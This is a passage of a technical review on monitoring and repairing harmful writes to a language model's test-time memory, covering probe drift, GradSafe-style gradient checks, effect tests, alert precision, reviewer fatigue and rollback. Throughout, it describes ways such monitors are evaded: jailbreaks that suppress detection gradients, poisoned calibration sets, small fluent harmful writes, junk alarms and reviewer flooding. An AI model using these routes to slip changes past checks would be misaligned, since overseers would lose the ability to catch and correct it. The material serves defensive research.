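Monitors that read a language model's internal activations often get worse when the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of activations, to recognise four conditions such as harmful requests and personal information. Duan then kept the probes fixed while updating the two models in 12 ways, giving 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer and update. Duan counted a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 as large and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 as unusable.

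| Type of update | Probes with a large drop | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the weights with less precision) | 1–3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 43–54% | 13.75% |

Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had a large drop, compared with 8% of the probes that separate unsafe requests from similarly worded safe ones.

In most cases, the updated model still held the information but represented it differently. When Duan retrained a sample of the probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired probes without labels, by running the same texts through the old and new models and learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This fixed all 111 damaged probes in a follow-up test, although a probe counted as fixed if it regained half of its lost performance or its score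 rose above 0.70.

Nobody appears to have run this test with memory writes as the updates. Writes change a memory's output, which feeds into the model's later layers, so they could make probes on those layers outdated. A few writes might have little effect, but a memory that persists for months could move much further from its state when the probe was trained.

A probe can fail because it looks for a fixed pattern in the activations, which an update can shift. The system calculates the gradient norm afresh from the current memory, but a threshold set earlier would become outdated. Suppose only 1% of harmless writes have a gradient norm above 10 when a session begins, and after a month of use only 1% are above 5. A harmful write with a norm of 7 would now stand out, but the old threshold of 10 would miss it. If forgetting then cleared much of the memory, harmless text could repeatedly exceed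 the threshold.

If every reading of a write signal halves over time, harmful and harmless writes stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a fixed threshold catches fewer of the harmful writes. Tests of write signals over time should therefore also report the false positive rate and the detection rate at the threshold in use.

### What a better comparison would cost

A frozen reference addresses the fading signal most directly. For a single memory, the operator keeps a saved copy, gives it the same keys and values as the live memory, and records both errors. This adds one memory read per token. Measuring cumulative drift already requires the saved copy.

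The comparison is harder if the model has memories in several layers, because an early memory's output affects the keys and values that reach later ones. A saved copy of a later memory would therefore receive inputs that the live writes had already affected. Avoiding this requires running the whole model a second time with every memory frozen, which roughly doubles the computation and removes much of the appeal of using write signals.

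A frozen reference also becomes outdated. After a month of legitimate learning, it would show large errors on everything the user had taught the system since the copy was made. The operator has to update it from time to time, but an automatic update would also copy any harmful writes. It is safer to test the live memory on questions with known answers before saving it as the new reference, and to keep the original copy too. This requires extra testing time and storage.

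The operator needs to recalibrate thresholds regularly on text known to be harmless. The system can run this text through a temporary copy of the live memory, record the write signals and discard the copy. Recalibrating on 1,000 texts after every write, as Schirmer and colleagues did with images, would mean processing 1,000 extra texts per write. Using 100 texts after every 100 writes would reduce the average to one. Schirmer and colleagues found that 100 images worked nearly as well as 1,000, with a slight delay in one setting.

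A small set of harmless texts is less suitable for choosing a threshold with a low false positive rate. If the threshold is the highest of 100 independent harmless readings, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from almost zero to 3.6%. If it is the tenth highest of 1,000, the range narrows to about 0.5% to 1.7%. The texts must also resemble what the system reads, as the false alarms on harmless Swahili conversations showed.

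Recalibration can hide damage too. If harmful writes make the memory worse at handling ordinary text, readings on the harmless set will rise, and the recalibrated threshold will rise with them. Schirmer and colleagues reduce this risk by tying the error-rate limit to the original model while letting the uncertainty threshold move. A memory monitor could likewise raise an alarm when readings on the harmless set rise a lot.

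Cumulative drift can reveal changes that no single write would. Suppose the threshold on write size is 1 and the memory makes 100 writes of size 0.1, so none raises an alarm. If all the writes push the weights in the same direction, the drift reaches 10, whereas if their directions are unrelated, it reaches only about 1. Tracking drift therefore helps detect a steady push, provided the operator knows how much drift is normal after that many writes.

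Forgetting makes a memory drift further from its saved state as a session goes on, even if the text adds nothing new. With the forgetting gate held at 0.01, the memory keeps only about 37% of its old content after 100 tokens. To set a useful limit on drift, the operator would need records of harmless sessions of many lengths as well as the saved copy.

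## Do the direction and effect of a write say more than its size?

Two memory writes of the same size can have opposite effects. Suppose an office assistant's memory has two weights, currently (1, 0). It answers a query by multiplying each number in the query by the matching weight and adding the results. The query (1, 0) stands for "Does a refund need a manager's approval?", and a positive answer means yes. Lowering the first weight moves the answer towards no, so the harmful direction is (−1, 0).

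| Write | Size | Answer after the write | Cosine with the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 3 (a firmer yes) | −1 |
| (−2, 0) | 2 | −1 (no) | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 1 (unchanged) | 0 |
| (−0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 (still yes) | 1 |

The cosine of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their norms. It separates the three large writes, which size cannot do. But it gives the tiny write in the last row the same score as the write that reversed the answer, so a direction check still needs the size. An effect check doesn't need the cosine, because it applies the write to a copy of the memory and repeats the question.

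In a real memory with thousands of weights, nobody knows the harmful direction beforehand, so an operator would have to estimate it from examples. Experiments on image classifiers provide some evidence that knowing a gradient's direction as well as its size is useful. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* that earlier gradient-based detectors of unfamiliar images, including GradNorm, relied mainly on the norm. They reduced each gradient to a short list of numbers that preserves its size and most of its direction, and fed it to six existing detectors. Combined with the classifier's activations, the shortened gradients cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar by 11.15 percentage points compared with the best earlier method. But one of the six detectors fell to chance level, and the tests only measured how well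 the detectors recognized novelty, which may not indicate harm.

### Comparing directions: GradSafe

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, used gradient direction to detect harmful prompts. Their detector works on an ordinary language model and never changes its weights. It calculates gradients only to compare them:

1. Take two harmful and two harmless reference prompts and pair each with the reply "Sure". Calculate the gradient of the model's loss on that reply with respect to its weights.
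2. Cut the gradient of every weight matrix into rows and columns. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, this gives about 2.5 million slices.
3. For each slice, average the harmful prompts' gradients to get a reference pattern. Keep the slice if the harmful prompts' average cosine with this pattern is more than 1 higher than the harmless prompts' average. About 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns pass.
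4. Pair a new prompt with "Sure", calculate its cosine with the reference pattern on every slice kept, and average the results. Flag the prompt if the average exceeds 0.25.

The method relies on a safety-trained model being unlikely to reply "Sure" to a dangerous request. Xie and colleagues conjecture that making this reply more likely would require undoing some of the safety training, and that this would take a similar change to the weights whatever the request is about.

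GradSafe outperformed Llama Guard, a version of the same model trained further on about 10,000 prompts and responses, on two datasets. The comparison used AUPRC, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. GradSafe scored 0.755 on real user prompts from ToxicChat, compared with 0.635 for Llama Guard, and 0.936 on XSTest, compared with 0.889. Its advantage on ToxicChat depended on selecting slices of the gradient, because its score fell to 0.633 when the whole gradient was treated as one long list.

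Safety training mattered even more: on a version of Llama-2 without it, the XSTest score dropped from 0.936 to 0.574. Random guessing would score about 0.44. A Titans memory's own loss rewards accurate recall and includes nothing like refusal, so there is no obvious reason for harmful writes to share a direction.

### What later tests found

GradSafe did not perform well against attacks that disguise a request or make compliance seem natural. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set GradSafe's threshold to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, then measured how many attacks it caught.

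| Model | Direct harmful requests | Attacker supplies the start of a compliant reply | Optimised strings | Readable disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4% | 0% | 17.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.1% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 12.0% | 76.4% | 76.0% |

Hu and colleagues explain that some of these attacks already make "Sure" a likely reply, which suppresses the gradient used for detection. Shrinking a gradient does not lower its cosine similarity, so its direction must have changed too. The same thing could happen in a neural memory. If earlier writes had already made the model compliant, the next harmful text would not conflict with the model's behavior, and a check of this kind might miss it.

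GradSafe also did worse when the harmless conversations were real rather than machine-written. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 537 attacks that people had spread over several messages. Scoring three messages at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, GradSafe separated the attacks from 183 machine-written harmless conversations with an AUROC of 0.98. Against 2,000 real conversations, the AUROC was 0.76, and the threshold chosen on the machine-written conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. The harmless set included some real conversations with jailbreak templates, which makes the detector look somewhat worse, but the gap is very large.

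Scoring each message separately worked better (0.81) than scoring the whole conversation (0.74). Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since each unrelated message adds a gradient that points in a different direction. A memory that sums its gradients over a 512-token chunk could dilute a harmful sentence in the same way. On Qwen2.5 7B, however, scoring the whole conversation worked best, and every setting was close to chance (0.55 to 0.59). Automated attacks that start with innocent questions and escalate gradually were the hardest to detect. With three-message windows, the successful attacks scored lower on average than ordinary conversations.

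GradSafe is also slow and uses a lot of memory. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured 3.2 seconds per prompt and about 51 GB of extra graphics memory on Llama-3 8B, compared with 0.7 seconds and 22 GB for Llama Guard. GradSafe let through fewer jailbreak prompts, 63% on average compared with 70% for Llama Guard.

### A reference direction for a moving memory

Direction would be much cheaper to check in a memory, because the update already supplies the gradient. In a matrix memory, with *e* for the error signal 2(*Mk* − *v*) and *R* for a stored table of reference values, the gradient's overlap with the reference is

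*e*ᵀ*Rk*

This takes about as much computation as reading the memory once and doesn't require building the full gradient. Dividing the result by the two norms gives the cosine.

The harder problem is choosing a reference that works for harmful writes in general. In a matrix memory, the cosine between two tokens' gradients is the cosine between their keys times the cosine between their errors. Suppose the reference comes from a false instruction about refunds. If a false instruction about passwords has key and error cosines of 0.3 with it, the gradient cosine is only 0.09. A harmless note about refunds might easily score higher. Unless outer training happens to give harmful writes something in common, the operator would need references for every subject of concern, and they would mostly detect the subject rather than the harm.

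A reference direction also becomes outdated as the memory changes. Suppose the memory returns (3, 4) for some key and a harmful text presents the value (−3, −4). The error, *Mk* − *v*, is (6, 8), and the operator saves its direction as the reference. Later, legitimate writes change the stored value to (5, −10). The same harmful text now gives an error of (8, −6). The error's size is still 10, but its cosine with the reference is 0, so the check misses the text that the reference was taken from.

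The operator therefore has to recalculate the references from stored examples as the memory changes. *FLTrust* (2020) uses a fresh reference of this kind in federated learning, where many devices propose updates to a shared model. The server calculates its own update from a small trusted dataset and scores each device's update by its cosine with that one. It excludes updates with a negative cosine and rescales the others to the size of its own. This makes sense when every device is learning the same task. But a memory is supposed to store unrelated facts, so a legitimate write may have a cosine near zero with any trusted update, and an operator who copied the rule would discard much of what the memory should learn.

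A reference can still rank writes correctly but have the wrong threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze linear probes and their thresholds while replacing the underlying language models. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of them. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts restored the intended rate in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase. The stored prompts need protection, however, because after 1% of a 1,000-prompt set was replaced with chosen harmful prompts, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

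A different kind of reference would come closer to what GradSafe measures. The operator could calculate the gradient of the whole model's loss on a set of harmful replies with respect to the memory's weights. The dot product of this gradient and a proposed write predicts how much the write would change that loss. A clearly negative result means that the write would make the harmful replies more likely. Nobody appears to have tried this on a neural memory. The prediction is accurate only for small writes, and each refresh of the reference requires a backward pass through the model, so it may be simpler to apply the write to a copy of the memory and measure the change in loss.

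### Measuring the effect

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested this approach on language models that adapt to each request with a few gradient steps. They found that these updates can seriously weaken a model's safety training, and proposed a detector for the company running the model. The detector examines only the model before and after an update, so it doesn't need access to the data behind the update.

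The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with a target reply that a safe model should find unlikely. For each question *q* and reply *t*, it calculates how far the update lowered the model's perplexity on the reply:

*D* = PPL_before(*t* | *q*) − PPL_after(*t* | *q*)

It then divides the average of the 100 values of *D* by their standard deviation, which gives a statistic called Cohen's *d*:

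*d* = mean(*D*) / standard deviation(*D*)

If three replies drop by 2, 4 and 6, the mean is 4, the standard deviation is 2 and *d* is 2. A positive *d* means that harmful replies have become more likely. The provider flags the update if *d* exceeds a threshold set for that model.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B, with thresholds of 0.91, 0.56, 0.77 and 0.66 respectively. The harmful updates came from two collections of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones came from general instructions and mathematics problems. The researchers used half of the updates to set the thresholds. On the other half, the detector caught every harmful update and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones.

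These are the best results in this section, but the test was small. Each model had 49 harmful and 50 harmless updates in the held-out half, so the 2% false alarm rate reflects a single false alarm, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. The harmful updates also trained the model directly on the beginnings of compliant replies, which is close to what the detector measures. A memory write that stores a false fact might not change those replies. Antonelli and colleagues add that an adaptive attacker could probably evade the detector by learning or guessing the private questions, or by limiting the change on a similar public set of questions.

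Cohen's *d* has its own blind spot because it measures how consistent the drop is across questions. Drops of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give the same *d* of 2 as drops ten times larger (2, 4 and 6). Conversely, suppose the 100 questions cover ten subjects equally, and a write makes the model compliant on only one subject. If perplexity drops by the same amount on those ten questions and stays unchanged on the other 90, *d* is 0.33 however large the drop is, which is below all four thresholds. Calculating *d* separately for each subject would help, but the results would be noisier with only ten questions per subject.

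Shire and Kim's experiments support testing each category of harm separately. An attacker who controlled a model update reduced a probe's detection of one category in three of five runs, and two checks that needed no new labels did not detect this. A check on labelled harmful prompts from all the categories caught each case, although they added it after seeing the results.

For a Titans-style memory, the system would make the proposed write on a temporary copy and run the questions there. It would have to turn off writing during the test or discard the copy afterwards, so that the memory doesn't learn from the harmful questions. If each question and reply together take 40 tokens, 100 of them take 4,000 tokens, about eight times the length of a 512-token chunk. Checking every chunk this way would multiply the computation needed to read a document several times over.

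The perplexities before the update should come from a saved state that the operator has tested, not just from the memory one write earlier. Otherwise, the writes in a long series of small harmful changes could each pass the check. The forecasting experiments in *The Premise Is the Problem* support this, since only the frozen model's errors continued to show a lasting change.

The questions must also match the harm the operator is worried about. The false instruction about refunds would probably not change perplexity on bomb-making replies. Asking whether refunds need approval would detect it, but a genuine policy change would give the same result.

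| Check | Extra work | Needed in advance | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very little for the gradient norm; a copy of the old weights for write size | A threshold from harmless writes | Small harmful writes; the difference between a harmful and a harmless write of equal size |
| Direction | About one memory read per token for each reference, plus regular recalculation | Examples of harmful writes | Harm unlike the examples; harmful text diluted by the rest of its chunk |
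| Effect | A trial write and a full run of the test questions | Private questions, target replies and a tested starting state | Changes the questions don't cover; harm confined to a few questions |

### Using size to decide when to test the effect

One compromise is a cascade, in which the system measures the size of every write and tests the effect of only the large ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 writes, 20 were harmful, and a surprise alarm flagged 1,010, including 12 of the harmful ones. If write size flagged the same writes, the system would run the effect check 1,010 times instead of 10,000. If each check takes as much computation as reading eight chunks, the average extra computation per write would fall from eight chunks' worth to about 0.8. There would also be far fewer false alarms, because a write would have to fail both checks to raise one.

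The effect check would never receive the other 8 harmful writes, so even if it were perfect, the cascade could catch at most 12 of the 20. A cascade's detection rate is the share of harmful writes that exceed the size threshold times the share of those that the effect check catches. If the effect check caught 95% of the harmful writes it received, the cascade would catch 57% of all harmful writes. Improving the questions could raise this to 60% at most. Only a lower size threshold could raise it further, which would require more effect checks.

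The two checks may also differ most on the writes that matter. In Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, described earlier, the perplexity filter caught none of the readable attacks, while the model itself recognised at least 98.7% of them when asked. If the filter had decided which emails the model should examine, the two defences together would have caught none of these attacks. A fluent false instruction in familiar wording poses the same risk for a memory, because it may cause only a small write and still change an important answer.

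A cascade therefore needs some effect checks that don't depend on size. Testing a random 5% of the small writes would catch only 0.4 of the 8 missed ones on average, but over time the operator could use the results to estimate how much harm the size threshold lets through. A better way to catch the missed writes is to test the whole memory against its saved state after every 100 writes. Over 10,000 writes, that would add 100 checks, about a tenth as many as the cascade already runs. It could also reveal harm that had built up over many writes, but only after they had changed the memory. Returning to the last tested state would then discard up to 100 writes, most of them legitimate.

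## When should a flagged write go to a reviewer, and when should it be blocked?

Harmful writes are likely to be rare, which limits what an operator can do with an alarm. Suppose a service makes 10 million memory writes a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitoring hook catches 90% of the harmful writes but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These figures are illustrative, and 90% detection is generous given the evidence on surprise.

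The hook would raise 90 true alarms and 99,999 false ones a day, so its precision would be about 0.09%. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, or a full working day for more than 400 people.

If *p* is the share of writes that are harmful, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Half the alarms are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which means *f* = *rp*/(1 − *p*). Here that is about 0.0009%, or one false alarm for every 111,000 harmless writes. An operator would need to see about 330,000 independent harmless writes without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was that low.

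In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that people in the field still lack a clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate. In this example, a false alarm rate of 1% is more than 1,000 times too high.

### A second check and a ranked queue

A second check on the flagged writes can help a great deal. Suppose it also catches 90% of harmful writes but has a false positive rate of 0.1%. If its errors are independent of the hook's, it sends 81 true alarms and 100 false ones to review. One reviewer could check all 181 in about six hours, and 45% would be true alarms.

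Independence is a strong assumption, because two checks that both react to unfamiliar text tend to fail on the same documents. In the worst case, the hook has already flagged every harmless write that the second check would flag, so about 10,000 false alarms would remain instead of 100, and precision would be below 1%. A record of who sent the text is less likely than another write signal to fail on the same documents as the gradient.

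A false positive rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically checks the commands it runs. Besthub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports that this check had a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real requests and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted. At 0.4%, the second check would forward 400 false alarms, and precision would fall to 17%. The test of the before-and-after detector described earlier was far too small to establish a rate this low.

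A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust to the number of available reviewers. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) studies this problem in corporate security teams. In one company's network, six rules in a single tool produced 15,060 alerts in a week. The researchers gave each alert a risk score so that analysts could start with the highest-scoring alerts and stop when they ran out of time. The score depended on the rule's severity, the number and variety of alerts that occurred close together, and whether the alert was rare or irregular. Ranking by this score had an average AUROC of 0.92 over eight datasets, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. Four of the five environments were test networks, and the attack on the company's network was simulated.

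An operator could rank memory writes in a similar way, for example by scoring them higher when several write signals are unusual for the same sender in one session. Ranking keeps the workload manageable but leaves the alarms at the bottom of the list unread. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts that nobody decides on. With the hook alone, this rate would be about 95% for a team of 20 reviewers.

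### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can't tell from a gradient norm of 10 alone whether a write is harmful. The alarm has to include the text that caused it, with the tokens that contributed most to the write marked. It should also give the normal range of the reading at that point in a session and what the memory currently returns on the same subject.

An effect check would show the reviewer most clearly what the write changed. For the false refund instruction, the reviewer would see the answer to "Does a refund need a manager's approval?" change from yes to no. Since a real policy change would look the same, the alarm should also name the sender.

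Evidence from memories stored as text supports recording the sender of each write. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a test that planted 30 false or hostile entries in an agent's memory and compared seven ways of cleaning it. The score rewarded removing the bad entries, keeping the useful ones and preventing the bad ones from coming back, and a perfect score was 1. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of the seven. Deleting what a set of content detectors flagged scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. The detectors look for injected commands and leaked secrets, but the planted entries were plausible-sounding facts.

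The reviewer should have the original text as well as any summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work on possible attacks in which reviewers receive harmless-looking summaries. If the memory belongs to one person, showing the original to a reviewer reduces that person's privacy. That person could review the flagged write instead, unless they are the attacker.

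### How reliable is the reviewer?

People who approve many requests may stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as a reason for adding an automatic check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe.

According to the website Hyrax, an Anthropic study directly compared testers with an automatic check. The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the comparison to justify a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

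Hospitals have more experience with this problem. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts (median 87%). One medical centre withdrew a system that raised 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant, and introduced a new version with 75% fewer alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding can become a habit that makes clinicians miss true alerts.

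But an override can also be the right decision, as *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out. If 92% of alerts are insignificant, a doctor should override most of them. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* adds that researchers measure alert fatigue inconsistently and often infer it from overrides and response times.

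If reviewers tire, sending them more alarms can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer received every action, compared with 42% when it received 64% of all actions. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't evidence about real reviewers, whose fatigue still needs to be measured.

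Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three roles with different attitudes to risk. It labeled 45 actions safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role, so reviewers of memory writes would probably need written rules about what counts as harmful.

Organisations also tend to bypass human review when the queue is slow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company as AI tools increased the number of code changes its developers submitted. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of reversed changes grew more slowly than the total, so quality didn't clearly fall. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that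 AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

An operator can watch for signs that review is failing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review times drop while approval rates stay the same. It also recommends moving reviewers between tasks and not letting people review output they benefit from approving. A more direct test would be to add known harmful examples to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

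### Six responses to an alarm

The available responses range from recording the write to stopping all learning.

| Response | Delay | Cost of a false alarm | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the write | None | Storage, and perhaps a reviewer's time later | Nothing, but a harmful write takes effect |
| Shrink the write | None | The memory learns a true fact more slowly | Part of the new content |
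| Skip the write | None | The memory doesn't learn a true fact | All of the new content |
| Hold it for approval | Minutes to hours | A reviewer's time, and a memory that lacks the fact meanwhile | The original order of the writes |
| Restore a saved state | Seconds, or longer if the system rereads later text | Relearning everything since that state | Legitimate writes made since then |
| Stop learning | None at first, but it lasts until someone restarts learning | No new learning for anyone who uses the memory | All later content |

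Shrinking a write is a mild response, but repetition can defeat it. Suppose a normal write moves the memory a quarter of the remaining distance towards a new value. After eight repetitions, the memory is 90% of the way there. If the system cuts each write to a tenth of its size, getting that far takes about 91 repetitions, which may not stop someone who can send messages automatically.

Holding a write for review is difficult because the memory keeps changing while the reviewer decides. Suppose the memory is empty and the system holds a write that would store (3, 4). Before the reviewer decides, the same fact arrives again and the system accepts it. If the reviewer then approves the first write and the system adds the change it calculated earlier, the memory returns (6, 8) instead of (3, 4). To avoid this, the system should save the text and recalculate the write after approval.

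Even after recalculation, a write approved late can overwrite a newer one. Suppose the system holds for review a note saying the refund limit is £5,000, and an hour later accepts a correction to £6,000. If the reviewer then approves the first note, it changes the limit in memory to £5,000. The system would have to check for newer writes on the same subject before applying an approved one.

The severe responses need more evidence than a single alarm. With a false positive rate of 1%, a rule that stopped learning after one alarm would do so about once every 100 harmless writes. If the alarms were independent, requiring ten in 100 writes would bring the chance of a false stop below one in ten million per 100 writes. But a long document on a new subject could easily raise ten in a row. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) warns that false positives can set off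 harmful automatic reactions, such as wiping important data. The forecasting experiments described earlier also showed that a reset can damage the learner.

### Alarms that someone triggers on purpose

If an alarm can block writes, anyone who can trigger it can stop the memory from learning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) describes a "red herring" attack, in which someone sends junk data to cause false alarms and doesn't need to get anything harmful past the detector. Random characters might be enough to trigger an alarm based on surprise.

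Several later papers show what such attacks can achieve. In *RedHerring Attack* (2025), the attacker makes a detector report attacks on a text classifier that is still working correctly, which wastes moderators' time and may lead them to distrust the detector. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can use safety filters' false positives to block legitimate users' requests. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) describes an automatic repair that an attacker could trigger to change a correct prediction into a wrong one. The trigger worked only 5–20% of the time, but an attacker could keep trying.

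Someone who had planted a false fact in a system's memory could protect it by sending junk shortly before a correction was due. If the system responded by stopping all learning, it would never store the correction.

An attacker can also flood the reviewer. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among 50 routine ones. A guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer passes on 44 of them, well above the reviewer's capacity of 25, and the malicious action gets through 40% of the time. A guard that sends only 26% keeps the attacker's success rate at zero until there are about 100 routine actions, so the attacker can still succeed by sending more.

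The best defence is probably to limit the effect of each alarm. If one sender's text sets off many alarms, the system can stop learning from that sender while continuing to learn from others. It can also limit how many alarms per sender reach the reviewers, and require a second, independent check before it stops learning altogether. Learning should restart automatically once the memory passes its tests, so that nobody has to remember to turn it back on.

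### Why a write is hard to undo

For a matrix memory without momentum or forgetting, putting the gradient into the update rule gives

*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁(*I* − 2*θkk*ᵀ) + 2*θvk*ᵀ

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The second term adds the new content. The first term transforms everything the memory already holds, including any earlier bad write. If a bad write added a table Δ, then after one later write, what remains of it is Δ(*I* − 2*θkk*ᵀ). This equals Δ only if the later key is orthogonal to the bad write's key, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Otherwise, subtracting Δ removes the wrong amount.

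Suppose *θ* is 0.5, so that each write fully replaces the value under its key. An empty memory stores the false value (3, 4) under the key (1, 0), and a later write corrects it to (1, 1). If the operator then subtracts the original write, the memory returns (−2, −3), so the attempted repair corrupts a correct memory.

When the keys only partly overlap, the later write spreads the bad write's effect to other keys. If the later key were (0.6, 0.8), the false value's effect under the original key would shrink to 64% of its original size. The effect would also appear under the unused key (0, 1), with its sign reversed and at 48% of its original size.

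Subtracting a write can undo it in a purely additive memory, because later writes don't change earlier ones. In *Kathleen Remembers* (2026), subtracting one fact's writes reduced recall of that fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, which is about chance, while the model still recalled the other facts 84.1% of the time. These memories are the easiest to repair, but the size of a write to them carries no information about its novelty, which makes monitoring awkward.

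*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) measured the problem in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model with 20 KDA layers, by running the same text with and without one record and comparing the resulting memories. Immediately after the record, the typical difference was 30.8% of the size of the clean memory. After another 4,096 tokens, it had fallen to 4.5%. Subtracting the original difference at that point left an error of 27.5%, about six times the error from leaving the memory unchanged.

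A more careful method carries the original difference through all the later updates before subtracting it. This left an error of 4.4%, almost no improvement. The reason is that the record had also changed how the model processed the text that followed it:

final difference = original difference carried forward + differences added later

Subtracting the first part gives the clean memory only if the differences added later sum to zero. When Ramesh forced the later keys, values and gates to be the same in both runs, the method was accurate to within about six parts in a million. In normal operation, the later keys, values and gates differ between the runs because a layer's inputs depend on what earlier layers read from their memories.

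Replay was the reliable method. It restores a state saved before the record and processes the remaining text again, and it reproduced the clean state exactly in all 80 main test contexts. After about 88 tokens, it also needed less storage than carrying the difference forward, which took 481 KiB per token, compared with 41.4 MiB for a complete copy of the layers' recurrent state.

Replay takes longer the further back the bad write is. In a context of 128 records, it took up to 6.7 seconds, with an average of 3.5. Saving a copy of the memory after every record took 5.22 GiB. Saving one after every 16th record took 0.36 GiB and raised the estimated average replay time to 3.9 seconds. Replaying months of text would take far longer, and the operator would have to keep all that text.

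A Titans memory with several layers has no simple formula for carrying a difference forward, because the gradient for each weight depends on the other weights. Its updates also use momentum, so the saved state must include the momentum term. *Form and Function* (2026) studies deletion in learning systems whose optimiser keeps its own record of recent data. Clearing that record didn't remove the deleted data's influence. Among the practical methods, replaying a window of recent data left the smallest later error.

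### What replay leaves behind

Replay is exact only for the later text as the system recorded it. If the bad memory influenced that text, replay won't produce the memory the system would have had without it. Suppose the memory absorbs the false refund instruction, the assistant tells a customer that no approval is needed, and the customer repeats this in a reply. Replay would skip the original instruction but process both later messages, and the memory could learn the falsehood from them.

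Replay also doesn't reverse actions outside the system, such as a refund the company has already paid. Restoring an old state can even repeat such actions. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent may send a payment again after a restore, unless the system has recorded the payment and prevents a second one.

Operators therefore need to trace where the bad content went. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating it and recording what was derived from it before deleting anything, since deletion can destroy the evidence. Operators can repair only the copies and consequences they have found. They also need to keep the harmless memories, which was the main obstacle to successful repair in *MemSecBench* (2026), a test of attacks on agents' memories and of how well those memories can be repaired.

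It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. When Ramesh hid the record from the model's attention layers but left the KDA memory unchanged, the model stopped giving the deleted answer in all 40 test cases. But someone who already suspected the answer and could see the model's probabilities could still detect it, with an AUROC of 0.74. When told to forget instead, the model still gave the deleted answer in 33 of 40 cases.

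### Renewing a safety claim

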